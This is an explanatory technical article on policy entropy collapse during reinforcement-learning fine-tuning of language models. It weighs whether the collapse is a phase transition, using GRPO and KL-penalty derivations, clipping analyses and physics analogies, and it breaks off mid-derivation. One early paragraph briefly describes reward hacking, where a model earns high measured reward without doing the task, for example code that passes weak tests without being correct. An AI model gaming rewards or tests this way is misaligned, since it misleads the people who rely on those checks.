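# Policy entropy collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning as a phase transition

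## Policy entropy, its collapse, and what counts as a phase transition

Policy entropy collapse is a rapid fall in the randomness of a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the answers that scored well. A model that could once solve a problem in several ways often ends up writing nearly the same answer every time. Some researchers describe this fall as a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water boiling, while others see a smooth process that happens to be fast. The distinction matters in practice because a phase transition has a threshold, and a run that crosses it may not recover when an engineer restores the old settings. If the decline is smooth, small corrections should work at any point.

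### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a response, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is called the state, the next token is the action, and the policy, written π, is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. The model's weights determine the policy, so changing the weights changes the policy.

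Most of the evidence on collapse comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and replaced the usual reward model, a second neural network that scores answers, with a program that checks them. A verifiably correct answer earns a fixed reward and any other answer earns nothing. DeepSeek applied the same idea to its R1-Zero model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule that compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and a compiler that ran the model's code against test cases. A checking program leaves less room than a reward model for reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, which means earning a high measured reward without doing the intended task. But code can still pass weak test cases without being correct, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

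The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and the checker scores them. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so GRPO gives the step that solved the problem the same credit as the filler around it. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) tries to address this limitation. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages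 and lowers the probability of tokens with negative ones. When all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

A clipping rule keeps single updates small. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, above its value at sampling time, the update stops pushing it up. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, pointed out that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1.

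Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximize becomes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, and KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from the current policy π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy moves probability onto responses unlikely under the reference. The coefficient β weights the divergence against the reward, and the optimal policy has a known form in which β acts much like a temperature.

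DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty light. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two options and training pushes the split to 99 to 1. The divergence is then 0.637 nats and the penalty about 0.0006, compared with a reward of order 1 for a correct answer, though many such penalties can add up over a long response. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The DAPO team dropped the penalty altogether, arguing that a model trained for long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Any explanation of collapse based on β therefore also has to cover runs where β is zero.

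### Policy entropy and its collapse

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For the next token in state s it is

H(s) = − Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary and the natural logarithm gives the answer in units called nats. A choice between two options has an entropy of 0.693 nats when each has probability 0.5. At 0.9 and 0.1 the figure is 0.325, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.056. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, define policy entropy as the average of H(s) over all token positions in responses that the model itself samples, and this is the standard meaning. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall of that average towards zero.

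Policy entropy is already low before reinforcement learning begins. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it could in principle reach 11.9 nats, but grammar and context leave few plausible continuations at most positions. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on about 17,000 problems using GRPO without a KL penalty. Policy entropy started at about 0.37 nats, equivalent to a two-way choice with odds of roughly 88 to 12. By the end of training it was between 0.118 and 0.018 nats, depending on how many updates they made from each batch of responses. An entropy of 0.018 nats corresponds to odds of about 99.7 to 0.3. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose sharply early in training, then quickly flattened. Entropy can also collapse very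 early. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed runs on small hardware, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30.

Jin and colleagues also ran a version with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting value. The table gives their averages over five mathematics benchmarks. "Accuracy" is averaged over 64 attempts at each problem, and "coverage" is the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

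| Run | Final policy entropy (nats) | Accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, 2 updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, 4 updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |

The trained models have nearly the same accuracy, although the last two differ in entropy by a factor of 17. Coverage differs more, and the most collapsed of the four models solves the fewest problems in 64 attempts, as one would expect if it keeps repeating the same approach.

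Practitioners worry about collapse first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy samples, and a policy with almost no randomness rarely samples anything new. The second reason is specific to GRPO. Hao and colleagues explain that near-identical responses tend to earn identical rewards, so the advantages shrink towards zero and training stalls. *STARE* (2026) describes the result as a limit on the number of useful training steps. Jin and colleagues also found that calibration worsened after GRPO training. The model assigned higher probabilities to both its wrong and right answers, and the gap between the two narrowed.

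The evidence on how much entropy collapse hurts performance is mixed. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) concludes that premature collapse generally goes with worse performance. The DAPO team's first GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30 on AIME 2024, against 47 for DeepSeek's comparable model, and the team counted entropy collapse among the causes. Their fixes together raised the score from 30 to 50. When they added the fixes one at a time, the one aimed at entropy, a higher upper clipping limit, raised it from 36 to 38, though the order may have affected the size of that gain. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and performance varied so much across benchmarks that entropy was a poor general guide to performance.

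Entropy collapse is easily confused with training collapse and with the loss of strategies. In training collapse, the reward drops sharply. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) documents runs where this coincided with a sharp rise in policy entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that average token entropy can fall because the model loses whole approaches that worked, but also because it makes fewer errors or uses less redundant wording. Token entropy can also remain when only one approach is left. For example, a 1,000-token response at 0.018 nats per token has 18 nats of entropy in total, equivalent to a uniform choice among about 66 million texts. If all of those texts were the same proof in slightly different words, strategy-level entropy, the entropy of the distribution over distinct solution approaches or outcomes, would be zero.

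### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Water illustrates nearly all of the vocabulary. At atmospheric pressure, liquid water becomes slightly less dense as it warms until it reaches 100 °C, where it boils into steam about 1,600 times less dense. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies to drive the system through a transition. Density is the order parameter, a measured quantity whose value distinguishes the phases. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh instead use the difference between the liquid and vapour densities, which is convenient because it is zero when the two phases become the same.

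Boiling is a discontinuous, or first-order, transition because the density jumps. Such transitions often show hysteresis, a dependence on history. Very clean water can stay liquid some degrees above 100 °C, and steam can stay vapour somewhat below it, so within this range the state depends on whether the water was heated or cooled to its current temperature.

Under higher pressure the jump in density gets smaller, and at 374 °C and about 218 times atmospheric pressure it disappears. The transition at this critical point is continuous, or second-order, which means the density changes without a jump. Its fluctuations, however, diverge. Patches of denser and thinner fluid grow large enough to scatter light, which turns the fluid milky. The patches also take longer to even out, an example of critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears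 a point of instability.

At still higher pressures, there is no transition. Heating takes the fluid from a dense, liquid-like state to a thin, gas-like one, sometimes within a few degrees, but the density changes smoothly. Physicists call this a crossover, a rapid but smooth change that does not become singular however large the system is.

On a graph from a single experiment, a crossover and a transition can look alike. Strictly speaking, as *Lattice QCD* (2014) notes, phase transitions appear only in systems of infinite volume, and any finite sample rounds off the jump. Finite-size scaling gets round this by repeating the measurement at several sizes and asking whether the change sharpens in the way theory predicts. The usual quantity is the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push and has a peak near the transition. *Critical point in the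 QCD phase diagram* (2015) gives the rule for a system of volume V:

- at a discontinuous transition, the peak height grows in proportion to V;
- at a continuous transition, it grows as V^α, with α less than 1;
- at a crossover, it does not depend on V.

Physicists used this rule to settle a case similar to entropy collapse. When matter made of quarks and gluons (the constituents of protons and neutrons) cools, simulations show a pronounced susceptibility peak at a certain temperature, which looks like a phase transition. *QCD Thermodynamics* (2007) compared simulated volumes that differed by about a factor of ten and found that the peak did not grow with volume, so the change is a crossover. The 2015 study repeated the test in a very strong magnetic field, with one volume 3.4 times the other. A discontinuous transition would have made the peak more than three times as high in the larger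 volume, but the simulations showed no such growth.

Applying the test to language models requires choosing a measure of size, because a model has no physical volume. Parameter count, response length, vocabulary size and the number of training prompts are all candidates, and the test may give different results for each.

### Abrupt in time, or abrupt in a parameter

The definitions above apply to systems that have settled. On a graph of boiling, the horizontal axis shows temperature, and each point represents water that has settled at that temperature. On the usual graph of entropy collapse, the horizontal axis shows training steps, and the policy is still changing. The equivalent of the boiling experiment would be to train at a fixed β until entropy stops changing, record the final value, and repeat for many values of β. A jump in final entropy between nearby values of β would mean something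 different from a steep stretch on a training curve.

The literature on neural networks often treats a sudden change during training as equivalent to a sudden change in response to a control parameter. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) openly define a phase transition broadly, as a sudden shift in a system's behaviour as a function of a control parameter, and apply the definition to three cases. In the first, they varied a number in the prompt, and an instruction-tuned model's answer about whether the number exceeded 42 changed abruptly at 42. In the second, they varied the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is, and found that a small model's output changed fastest near 0.02 and 0.5. In the third, they used the training epoch as the control parameter, although an experimenter can't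 hold training time fixed as they can a prompt or a temperature.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, note that researchers who borrow terms from physics often substitute training time for temperature. They also cite a review by Bahri and colleagues, which cautions that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor there for a change of regime. A real transition can still happen out of equilibrium, but a fast change is weak evidence of one by itself. For example, R1-Zero's scores and response lengths jumped at step 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at that step.

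Ordinary learning can look sudden even when the training settings stay constant. Suppose the share p of responses that use one approach grows at each step by 0.05 × p(1 − p), starting from one response in a thousand. The share takes about 46 steps to reach 1%, 94 to reach 10%, and 182 to pass 90%, so its curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Halving the growth rate doubles these times, and there is no positive rate at which the curve changes shape abruptly.

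A training run can still pass through a real transition if some quantity drifts slowly across a critical value. Hong and Hong cite Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's model of grokking, the delayed and sudden onset of generalization in some small networks. In that model, a memorizing solution and a generalizing one exchange stability, with the hysteresis of a discontinuous transition. The competing solutions and the hysteresis are the evidence for a transition there, and a steep training curve alone would not be enough.

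### Tests for a claim of phase transition

A claim that entropy collapse is a phase transition in the physicist's sense has to pass four tests.

1. It names a control parameter, something an experimenter can set and hold, such as β or the learning rate. The entropy that a run settles at must change abruptly, or in a singular way, at a particular value of that parameter. The training step does not qualify unless someone identifies the quantity that drifts with it.

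2. The change sharpens as the system grows, at the predicted rate, for a stated meaning of "size". A steep fall in a model of one size is equally compatible with a crossover.

3. The right side effects appear. Near a continuous transition, entropy should fluctuate more and recover more slowly from disturbances. Around a discontinuous one, runs with the same settings should be able to rest at either of two entropy levels depending on their history, and reversing the control parameter should not retrace the path. A change made too quickly can fake this, since entropy takes time to respond to any new setting, so the experimenter has to repeat the loop more slowly and see whether it survives.

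4. The order parameter separates the phases, so that its value is enough to tell which phase the system is in. This is harder than it sounds. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), the proposed order parameter for grokking is an entropy computed from a network's internal representations. It fell in the networks that went on to generalize, but in some simpler networks it fell and generalization never followed.

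## The view that entropy falls smoothly, driven by each update

In the simplest account of entropy collapse, entropy falls smoothly, without a threshold. A pretrained model favours many of the answers that earn a reward, so most updates raise probabilities that are already high. Each update narrows the distribution slightly, and a few hundred of them remove most of its entropy. The fall looks sharp on a graph because early updates narrow the distribution much more than later ones.

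### Accuracy in exchange for entropy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for this account. The researchers trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. They set β to zero and took no steps to maintain entropy. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept declining towards zero, while accuracy on separate test problems rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

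The two curves are so closely related that a simple formula links them:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in coding.

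The formula implies that accuracy can't exceed b − a, the value it gives when entropy is zero and exp(H) is 1. A run that starts at 0.37 nats, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments, can therefore gain at most a × (exp(0.37) − 1), or 0.448a. By the time entropy has fallen to 0.05 nats, only 0.051a remains, so the run has already made 89% of its possible gain.

Changing the algorithm from GRPO to either of two alternatives left the constants a and b the same, and within the Qwen2.5 family both varied smoothly with model size. These results favour a single process over two phases, since a phase change might be expected to put a kink in the relation between entropy and accuracy. But the formula does not include time, so entropy could jump from 0.3 to 0.05 nats in one step and the points before and after the jump would still lie on the same curve.

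The relation also fails when researchers intervene to preserve entropy. Jin and colleagues' run with an entropy bonus kept most of its entropy and matched the collapsed runs in accuracy. The relation can fail without intervention too. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), the entropy of a one-billion-parameter model fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 nats in 120 steps and then stayed level for another 80, but accuracy kept rising for at least part of those 80 steps. Cui and colleagues don't claim that their law is universal, and they point to other models and training methods that produced different entropy patterns.

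### How one update changes entropy

The stronger part of the case is a derivation, which Cui and colleagues adapted in part from earlier work by Jiacai Liu. A language model first computes a score z(a) for every token a, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b))

where the sum runs over all tokens b. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each logit in each state separately. Real networks compute all their logits from shared weights, so this is a considerable simplification.

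Suppose an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz(a). Raising every logit equally would change nothing, so what matters is how far each change differs from the average:

Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) · [Δz(a) − average Δz]

The average gives each token a weight equal to its probability. The resulting change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ − Σ Δπ(a) · ln π(a)

Differentiating the entropy also produces a term Σ Δπ(a), but this is zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

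ΔH ≈ − Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

It remains to work out what reinforcement learning does to the logits. In the basic method, policy gradient, an average update with step size η changes the logit of token a by η · π(a) · A(a), where A(a) is the token's advantage. The probability π(a) appears because the model has to sample a token before it can learn from it. The result is

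ΔH ≈ − η · Cov(ln π(a), π(a) · A(a))

If a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the likely one is correct, GRPO's advantages are +0.33 for the likely token and −3 for the rare one. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives +0.3 and −0.3, whose covariance with the log-probabilities is 0.119, so entropy falls by 0.119η. If the rare token is correct, every sign reverses and entropy rises by 0.119η. In general, rewarding a likely token or penalizing a rare one concentrates the distribution, while rewarding a rare token or penalizing a likely one spreads it out.

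Entropy collapses if rewards usually go to likely tokens, as they do in a competent model. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It was large early on, when entropy was falling fast, then settled at a lower but still positive level. It was also higher on easy problems than on hard ones, as expected if the model's confidence is a better guide to the right answer on easy problems. The experiment compares the shapes of two curves and treats each whole response as a single action, so it is less conclusive than their abstract suggests in calling the match between theory and measurement exact.

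### Later corrections to the formula

The words "likely" and "rare" need a dividing line. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, found one by raising a single logit by a small amount ε and leaving the others alone. If the token has probability p, entropy changes by

ΔH ≈ − ε · p · (H + ln p)

The sign flips at p = exp(−H), the probability each option would have in a uniform distribution with the same entropy. This threshold is 0.69 at an entropy of 0.37 nats and 0.98 at 0.018 nats. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore count as rare in a confident distribution but likely in an uncertain one.

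An actual GRPO step on a sampled token moves the other logits too. Wang and colleagues show that the change in entropy then depends on the difference between the token's score, p(H + ln p), and the average score under the policy. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, rewarding the likely token lowers entropy by 0.040 units, while an equal reward for the rare token raises it by 0.356 units, nine times as much. But the model samples the likely token nine times as often, so the two effects cancel exactly, as they do for any distribution. Sampling likely tokens more often therefore does not lower entropy by itself. Entropy falls steadily only if advantages tend to be higher for likely tokens.

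This qualifies a claim in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which derives the same expression. The paper argues that collapse is easier to trigger than to reverse because training encounters likely tokens so often. Updates that lower entropy are more frequent, but those that raise it are correspondingly larger. The paper's experiments are more persuasive than this argument. The predicted entropy changes closely matched the measured ones, and a small fraction of the updates accounted for a large share of the total effect. The model explored but learned poorly when trained only on the updates that raise entropy. When it was trained only on those that lower entropy, reward improved early and entropy then fell rapidly. This suggests that some loss of entropy is part of learning the task.

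The covariance formula treats rewarding a likely token and penalizing a rare one the same way, but Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy loss. This is probably because GRPO penalizes every token in a wrong response, and most of those tokens were likely ones. Penalizing likely tokens spreads probability out, which partly offsets the narrowing caused by correct responses. Jin and colleagues were able to regulate entropy by reweighting only the tokens with positive advantages.

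#### The two clipping limits

Cui and colleagues' derivation also ignores clipping. Besides the upper limit on rewarded tokens, GRPO has a lower limit, which stops an update from pushing a penalized token's probability down too far. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it, under conditions that language models usually meet. They split the entropy change into a part due to the reward and a part due to each limit. The clipping parts remain even when rewards are random.

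A language model typically puts most of its probability on a few tokens, and clipping mainly affects the rare ones. The upper limit keeps entropy low by restricting how much probability rare tokens can gain when they earn a reward, while the lower limit keeps entropy up by preventing further penalties on rare tokens. These effects on entropy could have different signs if the distribution had a different shape.

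Jin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Entropy collapsed under the usual limits, which let a token's probability rise or fall by up to 20% in an update. Letting rewarded tokens rise by up to 28% made entropy increase during training instead. Letting penalized tokens fall by up to 28% produced the deepest collapse, while limiting the fall to 12% made the collapse milder. Making more updates from each batch of responses deepened the collapse under the usual limits, but made entropy rise faster when the upper limit was 28%.

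In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that even the number format can shift these limits. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes the measured ratio of new to old probabilities slightly too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and penalized tokens reach the lower one too late, and both errors reduce entropy. Collapse in such a run comes from this bias in the updates, though the cause may not be obvious.

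They also derived a bound on how fast entropy can change. If clipping keeps every probability within 20% of its old value, the entropy at a given state can't fall by more than 20% per batch of responses. A fall from 0.37 to 0.018 nats would then take at least 14 batches. The bound is approximate, because clipping only stops pushing a token's probability once it has passed the limit, and updates to other tokens can still move it further. The bound is evidence against a jump within one batch, but 14 batches is still a very short part of a long run.

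#### The balance between rising and falling entropy

Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because entropy also collapses without it. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with eight updates per batch to GRPO with one. With a single update, the policy being trained is still the one that generated the responses, so no token reaches a clipping limit. Both versions started with about 0.25 nats of entropy, lost most of it within 50 steps and ended near zero.

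Xu and colleagues then estimated each token's effect on entropy and added up the results. Tokens that lower entropy far outweighed those that raise it during the first 50 steps, and the net change approached zero afterwards. The formula they used, from Hao and colleagues, changes sign at the same dividing line as Wang and colleagues' single-logit formula but weights tokens differently, so which tokens matter most can depend on the formula.

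Rescaling the updates can correct this imbalance. If a batch contains updates that would lower entropy by a total of 3 units and others that would raise it by 2, multiplying the first group by 0.8 and the second by 1.2 brings both totals to 2.4. Xu and colleagues recalculated these multipliers for every batch, and their method produced the steadiest entropy curves of those they compared.

### Controlling entropy through a few tokens

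If the covariance drives collapse, limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance should prevent it. Cui and colleagues gave each token a covariance score by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. At the first training step of a seven-billion-parameter model, the mean score was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.112.

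The top half of the tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The two halves almost cancel, leaving a mean of about 0.003, which drives the collapse. The top 0.2% of tokens alone contributes 0.006 to that mean, twice its net value, so restraining these few tokens could plausibly reverse the trend.

Cui and colleagues tested two ways of doing this:

- Clip-Cov picks tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5, and leaves them out of the update. It removes only 2 tokens in every 10,000.
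- KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens and adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the responses. It affects 20 tokens in every 10,000 for the smaller model below and 2 in 10,000 for the larger one.

The table gives the reported average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. "Higher upper limit" is the DAPO team's fix, with the limit at 28%.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
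|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores, which put Clip-Cov slightly ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model. By plain means, both methods still beat GRPO on both models. Once entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. Cui and colleagues could also control the entropy level, which rose when they left out more tokens in Clip-Cov or strengthened the penalty in KL-Cov.

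This is good evidence for the mechanism, because an intervention on less than 1% of tokens changed the whole entropy curve in the predicted direction. It also undermines the idea of a fixed ceiling, since the new runs had higher entropy and higher accuracy than the old ones. It is weaker evidence against a phase transition, because Cui and colleagues tried only a few settings of each method and could have missed a jump between two of them.

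The methods don't prevent every failure. Verma found that Clip-Cov gave one run an early advantage, but the responses then became drastically shorter. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the accuracy of a Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer. Almost every response then failed, so GRPO had hardly any differences in reward to learn from.

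### A smooth law that produces a sudden switch

Steady growth can look sudden, as the earlier example of a spreading approach showed, and GRPO's own update rule exaggerates the effect. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The policy gives the correct one with probability p, and a checker that makes no mistakes rewards it with 1 and the wrong one with 0. In a very large group of responses the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's advantages are therefore

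- correct answer: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p))
- wrong answer: −p / √(p(1 − p))

Multiplying each by the probability of its answer gives +√(p(1 − p)) and −√(p(1 − p)). By the policy-gradient rule above, the gap between the two logits grows by 2η√(p(1 − p)) per step. The change in p is p(1 − p) times the change in the gap, so

dp/dt = 2η · [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

where t counts training steps. Nothing in this equation is abrupt, but the speed varies enormously. The factor [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.000985 at p = 0.01, so learning is about 127 times faster in the middle than near the start. At p = 0.01 the model almost never produces the correct answer and has little to learn from. Near p = 1 it almost never produces the wrong one.

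The equation has an exact solution, in which (2p − 1)/√(p(1 − p)) increases by η at every step. The table shows a run that starts at p = 0.01 with η = 0.1.

| Step | Probability of correct answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 72 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 98 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 125 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 197 | 0.99 | 0.056 |

At step 49, half the number of steps needed to reach an even split, p is still only 0.036. It then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in 53 steps. Entropy rises from 0.056 nats to 0.693 at p = 0.5, then falls as p approaches 1. If p starts at 0.001, it takes 289 steps to reach 0.1 instead of 72, but the climb from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 53. The less likely the correct answer is at the start, the more sudden the switch looks compared with the plateau before it.

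Most published entropy curves fall from the beginning, and the same equation also gives an immediate fall if the correct answer starts with a probability above one half. From p = 0.6, entropy drops from 0.673 to 0.325 nats in 23 steps, then takes another 71 to reach 0.056. Cui and colleagues observed the same steep fall and long tail.

The collapse in this example is also reversible. If the checker began to reward the other answer when p was 0.99, the policy would retrace its path exactly and return to an even split after another 98 steps. Little would seem to happen for most of that time, so an engineer might conclude that the collapse was permanent.

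Real training differs from the example in ways that change the shape of the curve. With groups of 16 responses and p = 0.01, about 85% of groups contain no correct answer and produce no update, which lengthens the plateau. The choice of algorithm matters even more. Cui and colleagues also analysed natural policy gradient, which changes each logit by η · A(a) without multiplying by the probability. This reduces the exponent from 3/2 to 1/2, so learning at p = 0.5 is only about 5 times as fast as at p = 0.01. The main cause of entropy loss in the example also differs from the one Jin and colleagues identify. At p = 0.9, about 90% of the loss comes from penalizing the rare wrong answer, because the example has no long responses in which a penalty also falls on likely tokens.

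### What the view leaves unexplained

Smooth updates don't rule out a phase transition. Water molecules in a kettle also move smoothly, yet the water boils, because phase transitions arise from interactions among a very large number of parts. The derivation above gives every state its own logits, so training on one prompt can't affect another. To that extent, the absence of a transition is an assumption rather than a finding. Petrenko and colleagues derived a version that allows for shared weights, where an update to one token also moves others with similar gradients. But their version describes one update at one state, not a whole run over thousands of prompts.

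In the two-answer example a single prompt switches suddenly, but policy entropy is an average over many prompts. Prompts with different starting probabilities would switch at different times, so the average should change gradually. Entropy can still fall from step 0, because every prompt on which the model already leans towards the right answer starts losing entropy at once. A sudden fall in the middle of a run is harder to explain, because many prompts would have to switch together. Shared weights might cause this, but none of these formulas shows that they do.

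The formulas predict whether the next update will raise or lower entropy, but not where entropy will settle, and small differences in settings can lead to very different outcomes. In Jin and colleagues' runs, raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% made entropy rise instead of collapse. Cui and colleagues found that an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001 did little, one of 0.005 held entropy steady, and one of 0.01 made it explode. The average effect of an update on entropy may well vary smoothly with these settings. But if that effect changes from negative to positive, runs on either side of zero can end with very different entropy, as they would at a phase transition.

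The two-answer equation is no use here, because whenever p starts above zero, the policy ends at p = 1 with no entropy. Changing η affects only how long this takes, and β does not appear in the equation.

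## The view that the KL penalty acts as a temperature with a threshold

Without a KL penalty, the two-answer run in the previous section always ends with all the probability on one answer. Adding the penalty makes the best policy a compromise between earning reward and staying near the reference policy, with the balance set by β. This policy has the same mathematical form as a physical system at a fixed temperature, with β as the temperature. That makes β a natural control parameter, and it implies a value of β at which a rare, well-rewarded answer becomes more likely than a common one.

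### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and let R(y) be the reward for response y. The best policy maximizes

Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

while its probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to each π(y) must equal the same constant c:

R(y) − β · [ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] = c

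Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) times a constant, and the constant has to make the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is therefore

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective in a way that shows this is the only optimum. For any policy π,

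average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. For each β above zero, training with a KL penalty therefore pulls the policy towards a single fixed target.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula from statistical physics through control theory in the 2000s and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

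### Temperature, energy and free energy

In physics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T), if T is in units of energy. This is the Boltzmann distribution. When several microscopic arrangements share the same energy, their number multiplies the probability. The optimal policy matches it term by term:

| Physics | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
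|---|---|
| Temperature | β |
| Energy of a state | Negative reward of a response |
| Number of arrangements with that energy | Reference probability |
| Partition function (the normalizing sum) | Z |
| Free energy at equilibrium | −β · ln Z |

At a high temperature, energy has little effect on the optimal policy, which stays close to the reference. As the temperature falls, the policy concentrates probability on the highest-reward responses that the reference can produce.

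At a fixed temperature T, a physical system with energy E and entropy S settles where its free energy, F = E − TS, is lowest. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning by replacing E with negative reward, T with β, and S with the negative of the KL divergence. Minimizing free energy is then the same as maximizing reward minus the KL penalty.

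The entropy in this analogy measures closeness to the reference policy, so it always falls as β falls. Policy entropy is a different quantity and can rise when β falls, as it did in the two-answer example while the correct answer was still rare.

### A rare response with a high reward

Suppose responses earn a reward of either 1 or 0, and the reference policy produces the rewarded ones with total probability p₀. Their probability under the optimal policy is

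p = p₀ · exp(1/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp(1/β))

Dividing the rewarded share by the unrewarded share and taking logarithms gives a simpler form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1/β − ln((1 − p₀) / p₀)

The rewarded responses start with a handicap of ln((1 − p₀)/p₀), and the reward contributes 1/β. Plotted against 1/β, p is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. It passes through one half where the two terms are equal:

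β\* = 1 / ln((1 − p₀) / p₀)

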